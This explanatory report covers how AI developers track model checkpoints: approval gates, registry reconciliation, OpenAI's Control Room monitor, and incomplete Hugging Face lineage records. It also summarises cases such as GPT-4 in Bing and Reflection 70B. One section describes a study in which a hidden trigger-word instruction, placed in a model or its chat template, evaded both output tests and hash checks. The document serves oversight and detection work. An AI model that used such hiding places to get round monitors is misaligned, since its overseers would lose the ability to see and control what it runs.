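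In both cases, the released model had worse capability scores. The opposite error is more worrying for a safety review. If outside experts test an early checkpoint for dangerous abilities and the developer then keeps training, their results may understate what the released model can do.

Unlike the policies above, OpenAI's system card for o1 (December 2024) names the checkpoints that were tested. External testers and OpenAI's Preparedness team used a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety tests used the version released on 5 December. OpenAI said the two differed by incremental training that improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and concluded that the results from the near-final checkpoint still applied to the released version.

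That was a decision about coverage, and it may well have been correct. Under the rule, OpenAI could have reached the same result by approving the release hash and citing the older tests as evidence, with a note on what had changed. The rule requires a recorded decision about the new weights, but not a repeat of every test. It rules out test results with no hash, because without one nobody can tell whether the tested weights differ from the released ones.

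### The cost of strict re-review

An approval can cover resharding in advance at little risk, because resharding doesn't change the model's weights. The strictest policy, reviewing every new hash, would mean reviewing the same weights over and over on ByteDance's platform, which has about 190 reshardings a day. Approving resharding in advance removes nearly all of this work. Format conversions can also be approved in advance if a script can check them against the original.

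Requiring a new review is hardest to sustain when a model keeps training. Cursor has released a new checkpoint of Composer as often as every five hours, and no committee could hold a full review at that pace. Delays are a burden for the largest developers too. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did this because of concerns about security and dangerous capabilities, not because of a re-review rule. The decision shows that a company will accept weeks of delay when it considers the risk high enough, but it is unlikely to accept them for a routine update.

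Strict review can also make a product less safe for a while. If engineers train a model for another 500 steps to fix a newly discovered weakness, the approved version keeps running until reviewers approve the fix. If every small update has to wait for review, engineers also have more reason to bypass it.

Automated tests, such as OpenAI's lighter evaluations for updated models, are a compromise. They are fast enough for frequent updates, but they can miss faults that lineage would reveal. In the example of the misapplied penalty, the faulty model could score better than an earlier checkpoint on a test that counted openly discussed shortcuts. If the run's record included the reward settings, a reviewer could see that the penalty applied to the reasoning.

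A workable policy would therefore look at what changed as well as at the test scores:

| Change since the approved checkpoint | Requirement for the same use |
|---|---|
| Resharding, or a conversion that a script can check | Cleared in advance |
| A short run with the same data and reward, within a total limit | Automated tests, then a named reviewer approves the new hash |
| New data, a new reward, a merge or distillation | A new review, which may cite older results |

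The middle row is a compromise, and ten harmful examples in the data would be enough to defeat it. It works only if the data is the same, so the job should compare dataset hashes instead of accepting the engineer's description. The data is never the same for a product like Composer, which learns from new user responses each time. Its developer would have to approve the process that collects and filters those responses, test every checkpoint, and accept more risk than a company that updates its model twice a year.

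Reviewers can also vary the rule by use. In a sealed research environment, they could clear most kinds of training, since isolation and monitoring provide much of the protection. For staff use and release, they should clear far fewer. The number of reviews would then depend on how many checkpoints move to a new use, and far fewer checkpoints do so than training runs save.

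## Comparing the registry with the models that exist

A rule about which checkpoints staff may use works only for those that somebody thinks to check. To find unregistered checkpoints, the developer has to list the existing models without consulting the registry, then compare that list with the registry. This process, called reconciliation, resembles how accountants check a company's books against its bank statements.

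### Building the lists

The developer needs three lists, each from a different system.

The storage list comes from a program that goes through every disk and cloud storage account and records each model file's path, owner, date and content hash. The job list comes from the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, and from logs of which files each job wrote. The list includes checkpoints that someone has since moved or deleted. The serving list comes from the software that loads weights onto GPUs. It records which models are running, what they are used for and who can reach them. It should cover agents and evaluations on research machines as well as products.

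The same model will appear on these lists many times, partly because of resharding. The program should join the slices in each set of files and then group the sets whose tensor hashes match. It should keep converted copies separate, because they may behave differently. If the program can't read a file, it should report the file as unidentified rather than drop it.

The comparison itself is a series of subtractions:

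```
unregistered files   = (stored or produced by a job) - registered
missing parents      = parents named in lineage records - registered
unapproved uses      = (model, use) pairs running - (model, use) pairs approved
entries with no file = registered - stored
```

The third line subtracts pairs because each approval covers a particular use. "Approved" here includes models covered through a cleared change, such as a checked conversion.

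Suppose the developer in the earlier example runs this comparison. Since the reviewers' last decision, an engineer has registered mix-1 and connected it to one team's coding assistant. Another engineer has put the converted copy of the approved model into a public demo.

| Checkpoint | In storage | On the job list | Running for | Registered | Approved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base-90k | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Nothing |
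| chat-2000 | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Staff use |
| chat-2000-bf16 | Yes | Yes | Staff and public | Yes | Staff use |
| chat-2500 | Yes | Yes | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| side-800 | Yes | No | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| mix-1 | Yes | Yes | Staff | Yes | Nothing |
| copy-1 | No | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Nothing |

The subtractions give six results. The files chat-2500 and side-800 are unregistered, and side-800 also appears as the missing parent of mix-1. Neither the staff use of mix-1 nor the public use of chat-2000-bf16 has an approval. The registry entry for copy-1 has no file.

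A search for incomplete records would have missed the public demonstration, because the converted copy has a full lineage and an approval for staff use.

### What each gap suggests

An unregistered file is usually a leftover. Developers register only selected candidates, so a large developer could have thousands of these files. Access logs can help a reviewer sort them. A checkpoint that nobody has opened for a year is mostly a waste of disk space, but if an agent job loaded it this morning, somebody should explain why.

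A developer can also have the shared saving function automatically register every checkpoint with the status "not reviewed". An unregistered file would then mean that someone had saved it with other code or that registration had failed.

**A parent absent from the registry** may be a downloaded model, a model older than the registry, or an unreviewed experiment whose weights are now part of a model in use. The missing parent is worth investigating even if its file no longer exists, because its descendants may still be running.

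**A model served without a recorded approval** is the most direct evidence of a missed review, because the reviewer doesn't have to infer anything from the lineage. However, someone may have approved the model by email and never recorded it, or the serving software may have changed the weights' precision while loading them, which changes the hash.

**A registry entry with no file** often means that a clean-up script deleted an old checkpoint. This is a problem for an approved model, because reviewers can't retest it if someone later finds a fault. The file may also have moved to storage that the program can't see. If someone has overwritten the file, the comparison reports both an entry with no file and a file with no entry at the same path, which is good evidence that the weights changed after registration.

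Some gaps are only a matter of timing. For example, the two lists will disagree if the program lists the files at noon and an engineer registers a new checkpoint at one o'clock. The developer can wait a day and report the gaps that remain, but it should report unapproved uses immediately. The serving list should be a continuous log rather than a daily snapshot, because a snapshot taken at noon would miss a model that ran for two hours overnight.

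### Lists that don't depend on the engineer

If the engineer who forgot to register a model also supplies the list of existing models, the model will be missing from both the registry and the list, and subtracting one from the other won't reveal it. The same problem is less obvious when one system supplies data to another. A serving list that a script builds from registry entries will always match the registry. A job list taken from the experiment tracker will omit any run whose owner turned logging off. A useful check is whether one person could keep a model off every list just by not doing something.

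Google faced a similar problem with datasets. *Goods* (Halevy, Korn and colleagues, 2016) describes a catalogue that the company built without asking dataset owners to change how they worked. Programs searched Google's storage systems for datasets, then read production logs to work out which jobs had read and written each one. The catalogue covered six storage systems and more than 20 file formats, and reached 26 billion datasets, far more than the team had expected.

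Goods helped engineers find and manage data and was not designed to catch missed reviews. It is also ten years old and handled a different kind of file. It still shows that a large company can gather such records after the fact, though several of its design choices would need to change for checkpoints.

Goods grouped datasets by removing dates, version numbers and machine names from their paths, so that daily versions of one dataset appeared as a single entry. This rule is sensible for a search engine, but applied to checkpoints it could merge version 7 of a coding assistant with version 8, and an approval for one would seem to cover both. A reconciliation program should merge the slices of one checkpoint and keep different versions separate.

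The 26 billion datasets included only those that every Google engineer could read. Halevy and colleagues expected the total to more than double once they added restricted datasets and more storage systems. An AI developer's most capable models are probably in restricted storage, so a comparison that leaves it out would miss them. The program needs permission to list and hash those files, which creates a security risk. One way to limit the risk is to compute the hashes inside the restricted system and send out only the results.

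Goods also read only a sample of the log entries and followed lineage for only a few steps, because the full graph was too large. Even at one second per dataset, a thousand machines would have needed about 300 days to process the catalogue once. A sample can show how data generally flows through a company, but it could easily miss the one job that loaded an unreviewed checkpoint. AI developers have far fewer checkpoints than Google had datasets, so they should be able to read every relevant entry.

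Entries for deleted files need particular care. About 1.6 billion paths entered the Goods catalogue each day and about as many left it. Some short-lived datasets were the only link between two lasting ones, so Goods kept the entry for a deleted dataset until it had processed the lineage. It then marked the entry, waited 24 hours and checked again before removing it. A developer should be at least as careful with intermediate checkpoints. If it removes the entry for side-800 too early, nobody will be able to tell where half of mix-1 came from.

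### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have experience keeping a list of models because their supervisors have asked for one. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, asking banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. These were mostly statistical models used for tasks such as credit decisions.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The two other federal bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued the same new guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, lists the model inventory among the core pillars of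 model risk management, but notes that the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, according to the FDIC, which said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). KPMG adds that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

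In November 2026 the OCC published a separate framework for examiners who review banks' use of advanced AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". Its topics include extensions to model risk management, outside suppliers, and documentation and auditability (OCC, 2026). Newsroom America describes it as a resource for examiners, not a new set of expectations for banks. These documents contain no binding inventory rule that an AI developer could copy.

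Reconciliation also requires a second list to check the inventory against. If a bank relies on its business units to report their models, its inventory will miss any model they leave out, just as a registry would.

### Finding every running model

OpenAI has built something close to a serving list for its research machines. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks model workloads and can stop them. OpenAI says the system connects "every research inference workload", meaning every research job that runs a model to produce output. These jobs include evaluations, data processing and the attempts at tasks that models generate during training.

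According to ifeng's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, when a job asks for more output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room, OpenAI's central system, that the job is still allowed. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses the request. A researcher therefore can't keep a connected job off the list by forgetting to report it. Reconciliation requires a list that, like this one, doesn't depend on researchers' reports.

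Before a list of jobs could be checked against the approved models, each entry would also need the hash of the checkpoint the job loads and a reference to the decision that allows the job. An approved safety case, of the kind OpenAI has proposed for frontier training, could serve as that decision. If registering a job required a reference to its safety case, a script could list the jobs whose safety case was missing, out of date or written for a different model. This check would take seconds, but someone would still have to judge whether each safety case was sound.

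A system that never connects is a harder problem. Refusing permission works only if the software requests it, and an engineer could load a checkpoint with an ordinary open-source program that has no connection to Control Room. To find such systems, a developer can list all its GPU machines from purchasing or cloud billing records and remove those that report to the central system. It can also look for GPUs that are busy when the scheduler has not assigned them a job.

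The reports differ on how much the system covers so far. OpenAI's own page refers to every research inference workload, while ifeng reports that the system covers all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. If the narrower description is right, a job on an older or smaller model might not be on the list yet. Public services run on separate, more centralised infrastructure, so a full reconciliation would also need a list from that infrastructure.

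### Why testing the outputs is not enough

A developer might hope to skip hashing the models on the serving list and instead test whether each service still behaves like the approved model. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They recorded what each deployment should contain across six components: the model, its instructions, its tools, the documents it can look up, the supporting software, and any step that edits its answers. They then changed one component at a time and checked whether evaluators noticed.

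The main study had 120 invented tasks for the original system and for each of the six altered versions. In one altered version, a smaller Qwen model secretly replaced a larger one. The team ran all the tasks with three pairs of models and three random seeds, which gave 7,560 scored examples.

| Evaluator | Original system accepted | Swapped model accepted | Average over all six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
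| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| Comparing hashes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The strongest judge accepted more altered outputs than any other judge. It was assessing the quality of answers, and the team had designed the changes to leave most answers correct, which a better judge is more likely to recognise. When the team asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of a suspicious system instead, it flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those with altered instructions, so its flags were useless for telling the two apart.

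For one pair, the replacement model scored higher than the one it replaced. A large downgrade was easier to notice. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model replaced a 7-billion-parameter one, a stricter set of rules accepted only 38.3% of the smaller model's outputs. Tests can therefore catch a careless substitution, but two checkpoints from the same training run are often much more alike than these two models.

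Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any evaluator. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' outputs on the test questions, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. After N randomly chosen questions, the chance of raising an alarm about the altered system can exceed the chance of a false alarm by at most Nε. Suppose each model always answers a given question the same way, and the two models' answers differ on one question in 10,000. With 500 questions, the gap between the two chances is at most 500 × 0.0001, or five percentage points. If the systems never differ on the test questions, no number of those questions can tell them apart.

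The team built such a case by adding a hidden instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared. On the ordinary tests, the altered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the same decisions as the original. On 58 questions containing the word, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The proof assumes that questions are drawn at random, so it doesn't rule out a tester finding the problem by guessing the word, but there is no reason to expect that to happen.

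The hashes got a perfect score because each alteration changed a component on the list, so its hash had to change. They did not detect changes to components that were not on the list. Changing a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words altered a third of the outputs, but the hashes still matched. The team then hid the harmful instruction in the chat template, the text that software wraps around each message before the model reads it. That version passed both the ordinary tests and the hash check, but produced harmful outputs on 86.2% of the questions with the trigger word.

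Hashes also flagged harmless changes, such as a reworded instruction that did not affect the system's decisions. A reviewer can therefore use a mismatch to find which component to examine, but not to determine whether the change is dangerous.

The study used invented tasks and models with at most 20 billion parameters, and it did not test an attacker who could forge the list of hashes. Its lesson for reconciliation should still hold for larger models, because it follows from how the two methods work. The serving list needs a hash of every component in use that can change the model's behaviour, including the chat template and sampling settings.

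### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before their "first release or downstream deployment". It said the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

Drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without going through that board. OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft's statement could also be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 later or for another use.

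Earlier reports support part of this account. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Bing's chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023, and Semafor wrote that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test. People using the chatbot would have had no reliable way to tell which model was answering.

If The New Yorker's account is right, a search for missing lineage records would probably have found nothing, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 itself and knew where it came from. The storage and job lists would have contained a model that everyone involved already knew about. Only comparing the serving list with the board's approvals would have shown that GPT-4 was running for members of the public in India without a decision allowing it.

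Even that depends on how the companies defined a use. A product team could regard a small test in one country as an experiment rather than a release. To catch such a test, the serving list would have to include experiments and record whether anyone outside the company could reach the model, and the approval rule would have to count access by any outside user as a new use.

The list would also have had to come from Microsoft. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* reports that a select few Microsoft teams had access to OpenAI's model weights. If Microsoft ran GPT-4 on its own servers, even a complete serving list from OpenAI would not have included that deployment. The same applies to any developer that gives its weights to a partner.

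A developer can reduce this problem by recording every transfer of weights, so that it knows which partners hold a copy. Its contract can require the partner's loading software to write each model's hash, purpose and audience to a log that both companies can read. If the partner pays by usage, the bills provide another list, which the partner's product team doesn't write. These measures would catch a team that skipped the board's review because it was in a hurry, but not a partner determined to hide a deployment.

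Better lists might not have prevented the test in India. If OpenAI advised against the test, some people there already knew about the plan. Reconciliation could have alerted the whole board, but stopping the test would have required a control that Microsoft could not override alone. For example, OpenAI could have supplied the weights in encrypted form and released the key for each use only after the board had approved it. The key would also have to stay inside software that enforced the approved use, because a partner that could copy the decrypted weights could run them anywhere.

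## Missing and wrong metadata

Reconciliation can show that a checkpoint exists and who is using it, but a reviewer still depends on the lineage fields in its record to learn where its weights came from. People often leave those fields blank or fill them in incorrectly. The largest measurements of this problem come from Hugging Face, where the field for a model's parent is optional.

### How complete the records are

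In March 2026, only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face had usable information about their base model, according to *TensorDex*. The information was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth and for more than 88% of those below the 40th percentile of downloads.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, got slightly higher figures from an earlier snapshot. On 8 August 2025, 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had a tag naming a base model, and 136,890 (7.1%) had one naming a training dataset. Jewitt and colleagues counted every tag, whereas *TensorDex* counted only usable information. The hub also grew by 43% in the seven months between the two counts. If both had used the same definition, only about 17% of the repositories added in that time would have named a base model.

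A third study, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher figure. Of the 317,133 language models it examined from January 2025, 93.46% had some text naming a starting model. The team looked first in each model's configuration file, where software often fills in this text automatically. They then discarded entries they couldn't match to another model in the set, which left 150,951 pairs of parent and child. A merged model can appear in several pairs, so the team identified a parent for at most 47.6% of the models.

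| Source | Models counted | What counted as a record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TensorDex* | All repositories, March 2026 | Usable base-model information | 25.8% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | All models, August 2025 | A base-model tag | 29.6% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | All models, August 2025 | A training-dataset tag | 7.1% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | Language models with a task label and configuration file, January 2025 | Any text naming a starting model | 93.46% |
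| Ajibode and colleagues | The same models | A parent found in the same set | At most 47.6% |

Measured rates of other kinds of documentation depend just as much on the definition used. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of Hugging Face models have no model card (the page describing a model) and that 8% give licence details. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found a card for 67.04% of 1.86 million models, counting cards as short as 11 characters. Ajibode and colleagues found a licence for 40.77% of the language models they studied after searching four places per model.

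Counting tags also misses parents that people describe only in prose. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) assembled 22 documented links between models and their parents. Fifteen had structured evidence such as a base-model tag, six rested on an official written statement, and one had weaker evidence. The set is small and hand-picked, but it shows that some models with blank parent fields have publicly known parents.

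### No parent, or no record of one

A blank parent field can mean that the model has no parent or that nobody recorded one. In the earlier example, "base-90k" and "side-800" would both have blank parent fields, though only "side-800" has a lineage gap. SLAI T-Rex's "missing" label has the same ambiguity.

This also makes the hub statistics hard to interpret. If t is the share of models with a recorded parent and s is the share trained from scratch, the records cover t / (1 − s) of the models that have a parent, assuming every recorded parent is real. *TensorDex* reports that fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of the hub by 2025. If the other 0.4% were trained from scratch, the records cover 25.9% of the models that have a parent, and more than 99% of the models with no recorded parent do have one.

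That value of s is probably too low. In the January 2025 snapshot, 48,168 of the 515,480 models with a known task were for reinforcement learning, and people often train small models of this kind from scratch. Completeness would be 28.7% if a tenth of the hub had no parent and 51.6% if half had none, and the blank fields alone are not enough to choose between these figures.

A blank dataset field is easier to interpret, because nearly every model learned from some data. But a format conversion or a simple merge uses no new training data, so this field also needs a "none" value.

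The remedy is to ask directly about a model's origin and reject blank answers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) took a similar approach, having annotators record on a form whether each model was derived from another model's weights. They answered "No" for a model trained entirely from scratch, and otherwise gave the parent's exact Hugging Face name if they knew it. Sharing an architecture or code with another model did not count as derivation.

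A developer's registry could require one of four declarations:

| Declaration | What the engineer adds | How a script can check it | Effect at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | The job that created the first weights | The job's log shows no loaded checkpoint | The path ends at a declared origin |
| Made from recorded checkpoints | Every parent's hash and the type of job | The job's log shows the same hashes | The gate checks each parent |
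| Downloaded | The source, exact version and hash | The hash matches the published file | The path ends at a declared origin |
| Unknown | Who searched for the parent, and where | No automatic check | The gate blocks the model until a reviewer accepts the gap |

Developers fill in compulsory fields. All 317,133 language models in the January 2025 set had an architecture type listed, while only 40.77% listed a licence, which is optional. This is partly because the set includes only models with a configuration file, and partly because a widely used software library needs the architecture type to load a model, so people who leave it out soon notice.

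The parent field has no such safeguard, because a model runs equally well with the wrong parent listed. If the registry didn't accept "unknown", an engineer who didn't know the parent would have to guess or falsely declare that there was none. Accepting "unknown" lets the engineer complete the form honestly and records that the information is missing.

### Entries that are present but wrong

Some entries were accurate when the software wrote them but are useless to anyone else. Ajibode and colleagues describe a compressed model whose name shows that it came from BLOOMZ, an open language model. Its configuration file gives the starting point as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", a temporary folder. Another model's entry is a cache folder in a staff member's directory.

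Other entries give incomplete names. "bert-base-uncased" leaves out the account that owns the model, so an exact-match search can miss "google-bert/bert-base-uncased". Dataset names have the same problem. Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of 12,514 distinct dataset references to a dataset on the hub, even after searching for the missing parts of names.

Some registry entries list a model as its own parent. This could happen if an engineer downloads a model, trains it further and saves it under the same name. A script can easily detect the loop, but it can't recover the earlier version that should be listed instead.

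**Merged models** can lose parents from lineage data even when the uploader recorded them correctly. Merged models on Hugging Face often list several parents. For their analysis of lineage chains, Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent so that they wouldn't count a merged model several times. That is reasonable for statistics but dangerous in a safety search. In the earlier example, a similar rule would probably keep the well-known "chat-2000" as the parent of "mix-1" and drop "side-800", the parent that reviewers most need to investigate.

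The most dangerous registry entries look complete but name the wrong model. *TensorDex* reports that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit fields by hand in ways that misstate the model's true lineage. The same could happen inside a company when an engineer uses an old registry entry as a template.

Suppose an engineer converts side-800 to bfloat16 with the cleared converter. The engineer copies the registry entry for "chat-2000-bf16" and changes the name and file hash, but forgets to change the parent. The entry now describes a cleared conversion of an approved checkpoint, so the gate lets staff use the model. If the engineer had left the parent blank, the gate would have stopped the model.

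The mistake also affects later searches, because the graph now lacks a true edge and contains a false one. Reviewers who quarantine side-800 won't find its converted copy, and if they quarantine chat-2000, they will block that copy even though it may be unrelated to chat-2000.

Storing the parent checkpoint's hash would not prevent errors from copied registry entries, because an engineer who copies an entry would copy the hash too. The approval gate needs a record from the training job itself showing which checkpoint it loaded. Without that record, a dashboard that measures completeness will count the copied entry as a success.

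### How common wrong entries are

In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared the listed parents of 101 models with the models' weights, and two listings disagreed with the result. A handful of models were also closer to another model than to their listed parent. If the 101 models were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could be between about 0.2% and 7%. The comparison can't settle whether a listing is wrong, partly because heavy retraining can hide a real parent.

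Even researchers who study lineage can record the wrong parent for a model. Ritch found a benchmark that listed a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's card lists a different parent, also with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shrink a model from 7 billion parameters to 1.5 billion, so comparing the sizes would have flagged the problem. A registry could run the same check on every declared parent.

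Filling in missing metadata automatically can add wrong entries. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that 54.17% of the model cards its software generated were entirely correct. Most of the others had errors in only one or two sections, but the errors included wrong dataset sizes and training settings, which a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt.

SemFin, a tool that Ajibode and colleagues built, predicts facts such as a model's licence and how it was made from its parent. It predicted the method correctly for 83.2% of the test models and the licence for 74.2%. It makes a prediction for every model, while the older methods it outperformed made none for 7.5% to 16.6% of them. Full coverage is useful in a survey of the whole hub, but for an approval gate it would be better if the tool could leave a field blank. A registry can use such predictions to prioritise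 records for human review, but it should store them separately from facts that a job recorded.

### Why people leave the fields blank

*modelDNA* (2026) calls Hugging Face's parent field "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". Hugging Face has asked volunteers to add missing metadata by hand. The parent tag normally comes from the model card's header, so people who don't write a card usually don't record a parent either. This may help explain why Laufer and colleagues found that models with no recorded relatives were far more likely to lack a card.

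For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. They found that time pressure and technical complexity also contributed to incomplete documentation. Undocumented base models were a barrier to tracing lineage for 40.0% of the publishers and 45.3% of the users.

Users also ranked a requirement to disclose dependencies among their top three governance measures, while publishers did not and preferred measures that make releasing a model easier. Yet when choosing a model themselves, 48.8% of publishers rated disclosure of the base model as critical, compared with 25.0% of users. Only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part, and people who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most.

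Model cards also get shorter as people build on one another's models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". But a parent model's name recorded automatically by a shared loading function is probably more reliable than one an engineer types from memory.

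### What applies inside a developer

An AI developer's registry should have fewer missing fields than Hugging Face, because the developer employs the people who train the models, controls most of the software they use, and can refuse to register a model with an incomplete record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that combining MLflow with DVC, a common setup, gives "full lineage". DVC identifies the exact bytes of every input, but the lineage can be full only for jobs that use both tools and record all their inputs.

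The percentages from public hubs therefore shouldn't be used to estimate a developer's own rate. The kinds of mistake are more likely to be the same, because company engineers also use temporary folders, copy old entries and run out of time. Companies may also have better records for main releases than for abandoned experiments, just as public hubs have better records for popular models than for obscure ones.

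Two older accounts suggest that even people inside a company may lack good records. *Characterizing machine learning process* (2018) reports that most organizations its authors had seen lacked a disciplined process for tracking data lineage. Some had lost training data when they upgraded laptops or shut down servers. In *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), only a third of participants documented their data by hand, and the rest didn't document it, because they lacked guidelines and suitable software. Both accounts are about data rather than parent checkpoints, and neither describes a present-day AI developer.

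A developer can measure the quality of its own records by taking a random sample of checkpoints from its storage and serving lists, not from the registry. For each checkpoint, someone compares the declared parent with the weights listed as loaded in the job's log, then counts blank, unusable and wrong entries separately. If the log is missing, they record the result as "could not check" rather than "correct".

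If a developer checked 300 randomly chosen checkpoints and found no wrongly recorded parents, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. It should report the rate for models in use separately, because a sample of everything in storage would consist mostly of abandoned experiments.

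## Exports, conversions and copies made outside the pipeline

A training job's log can show that a registry entry lists the wrong parent. But engineers make many model files by hand from a logged job's checkpoint, and those files have no job log to check.

Suppose a partner company wants to try chat-2000, the approved checkpoint from the earlier example, on its own machines. It needs a smaller file with a customer-support adapter built in. An engineer reserves a machine and creates the file with five commands. The scheduler records who had the machine and for how long, but not the commands, so the lineage graph gains no job or edges.

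| Manual step | Hashes that survive the step | Facts that only the engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the slices | Those of whole tensors | The source folder and the training step |
| Converting the format | Those of tensors without their names, with most converters | The tool, its version and its settings |
| Merging the adapter | Those of tensors the adapter doesn't change | Which adapter, and at what strength |
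| Lowering the precision | Only those of tensors the tool leaves at their original precision | The source, the target precision and any sample text the tool used |
| Copying to another storage account or to the partner | All | The recipient and the purpose |

The storage system may log the last step, but its log can't follow the file onto the partner's machines.

Joining the slices leaves behind the optimizer state, the step count and the position in the training data. If the step number was recorded only in the folder's name, it is lost when the engineer calls the new folder "export". The converted model also needs a configuration file and a tokenizer, which the engineer may take from another folder, and nothing in the weights shows whether those files belong with them.

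An upload history may not show which checkpoint a file came from. In OpenAI's official Hugging Face release of *gpt-oss-120b*, the message attached to the original weight files is "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", which describes only how the files were uploaded. OpenAI presumably knows which checkpoint it released, but an engineer who used the same default message for an internal copy might leave colleagues with no other record of its source.

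After an adapter merge, the file no longer contains the adapter as a separate part. People can recover an approximate adapter by comparing the merged model with its base, and the page for *Untitled LoRA Model (1)* gives the full command for doing so. The command names the public base model and the settings, but it identifies the merged model only as "merged_model", which appears to be a local folder.

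*Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B-IMat-GGUF*, a set of lower-precision copies of a model released in September 2024, is much better documented. Its page lists the source repository, the original precision, the exact build of the conversion tool and the sample text used to decide which weights to store more accurately. It also includes a warning that the source weights may be broken. But the model's developer had replaced the uploaded files within days, so only a hash or a commit, not the repository name, would identify which upload the copies came from.

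### Reflection 70B

The records for Reflection 70B were so poor that people still disagree about what its developers tested. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced the model on 5 September 2024 as "the world's top open-source model". He described it as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on data from Glaive AI, a company in which he had a small investment.

Outsiders could not reproduce the scores. VentureBeat (2024) reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found the uploaded model only matched the older Llama 3 70B on a broad test of knowledge and did significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed the upload to Hugging Face. He said the uploaded weights were a mix of several models and the version on the company's own servers did better, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).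 A commenter in SabinStargem's thread *70b* wrote that the first upload had also had a broken tokenizer and that the developers had already replaced everything once.

Artificial Analysis then got access to a private interface. The results were impressive but below the original claims, and the firm said it could not verify which model it was testing. Shumer also uploaded the weights again under another name, on a page titled *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B* that called them the "new, working version". Artificial Analysis found this version significantly worse than the private interface, according to a timeline reposted by Enigrand in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM*. Another tester, quoted in a thread started by gileneo (2024) in *Report*, found that a publicly hosted copy scored within a few percent of Llama 3.1 70B in every subject tried.

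The parent model was also in doubt. In *Weight diff visualization*, yumemio cited a Reddit discussion and wrote that the first upload apparently came from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Another user compared the first ten layers of the later upload with both models and concluded that it did come from Llama 3.1. If both are right, Shumer released weights with two different parents as the same model.

Some users suspected that the private interface was passing their questions to Claude, Anthropic's model. Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of Glaive AI, ran the interface and denied this. He said it ran on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to its code or servers.

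Chaudhary published a postmortem about a month after the launch, along with weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code. He had found a bug in the evaluation code that inflated some scores, according to a second report by VentureBeat (2024). The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 99.2% to 95.22%. Two other scores fell by two or three points and two rose slightly. Chaudhary admitted that he and Shumer had not checked whether people could download and run the model. Shumer conceded that the model had not reached the scores he announced.

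The bug explains some of the inflated scores, but not why the private interface did so much better than the uploaded weights. The postmortem also doesn't prove that the weights published in October were the ones behind the interface in September. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a model to imitate the odd references to Claude, though there is no proof that he did. The upload history of Glaive AI's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B* traces the October files to a repository called "test-reflect", apparently in Chaudhary's account, but it doesn't show which weights the interface had run.

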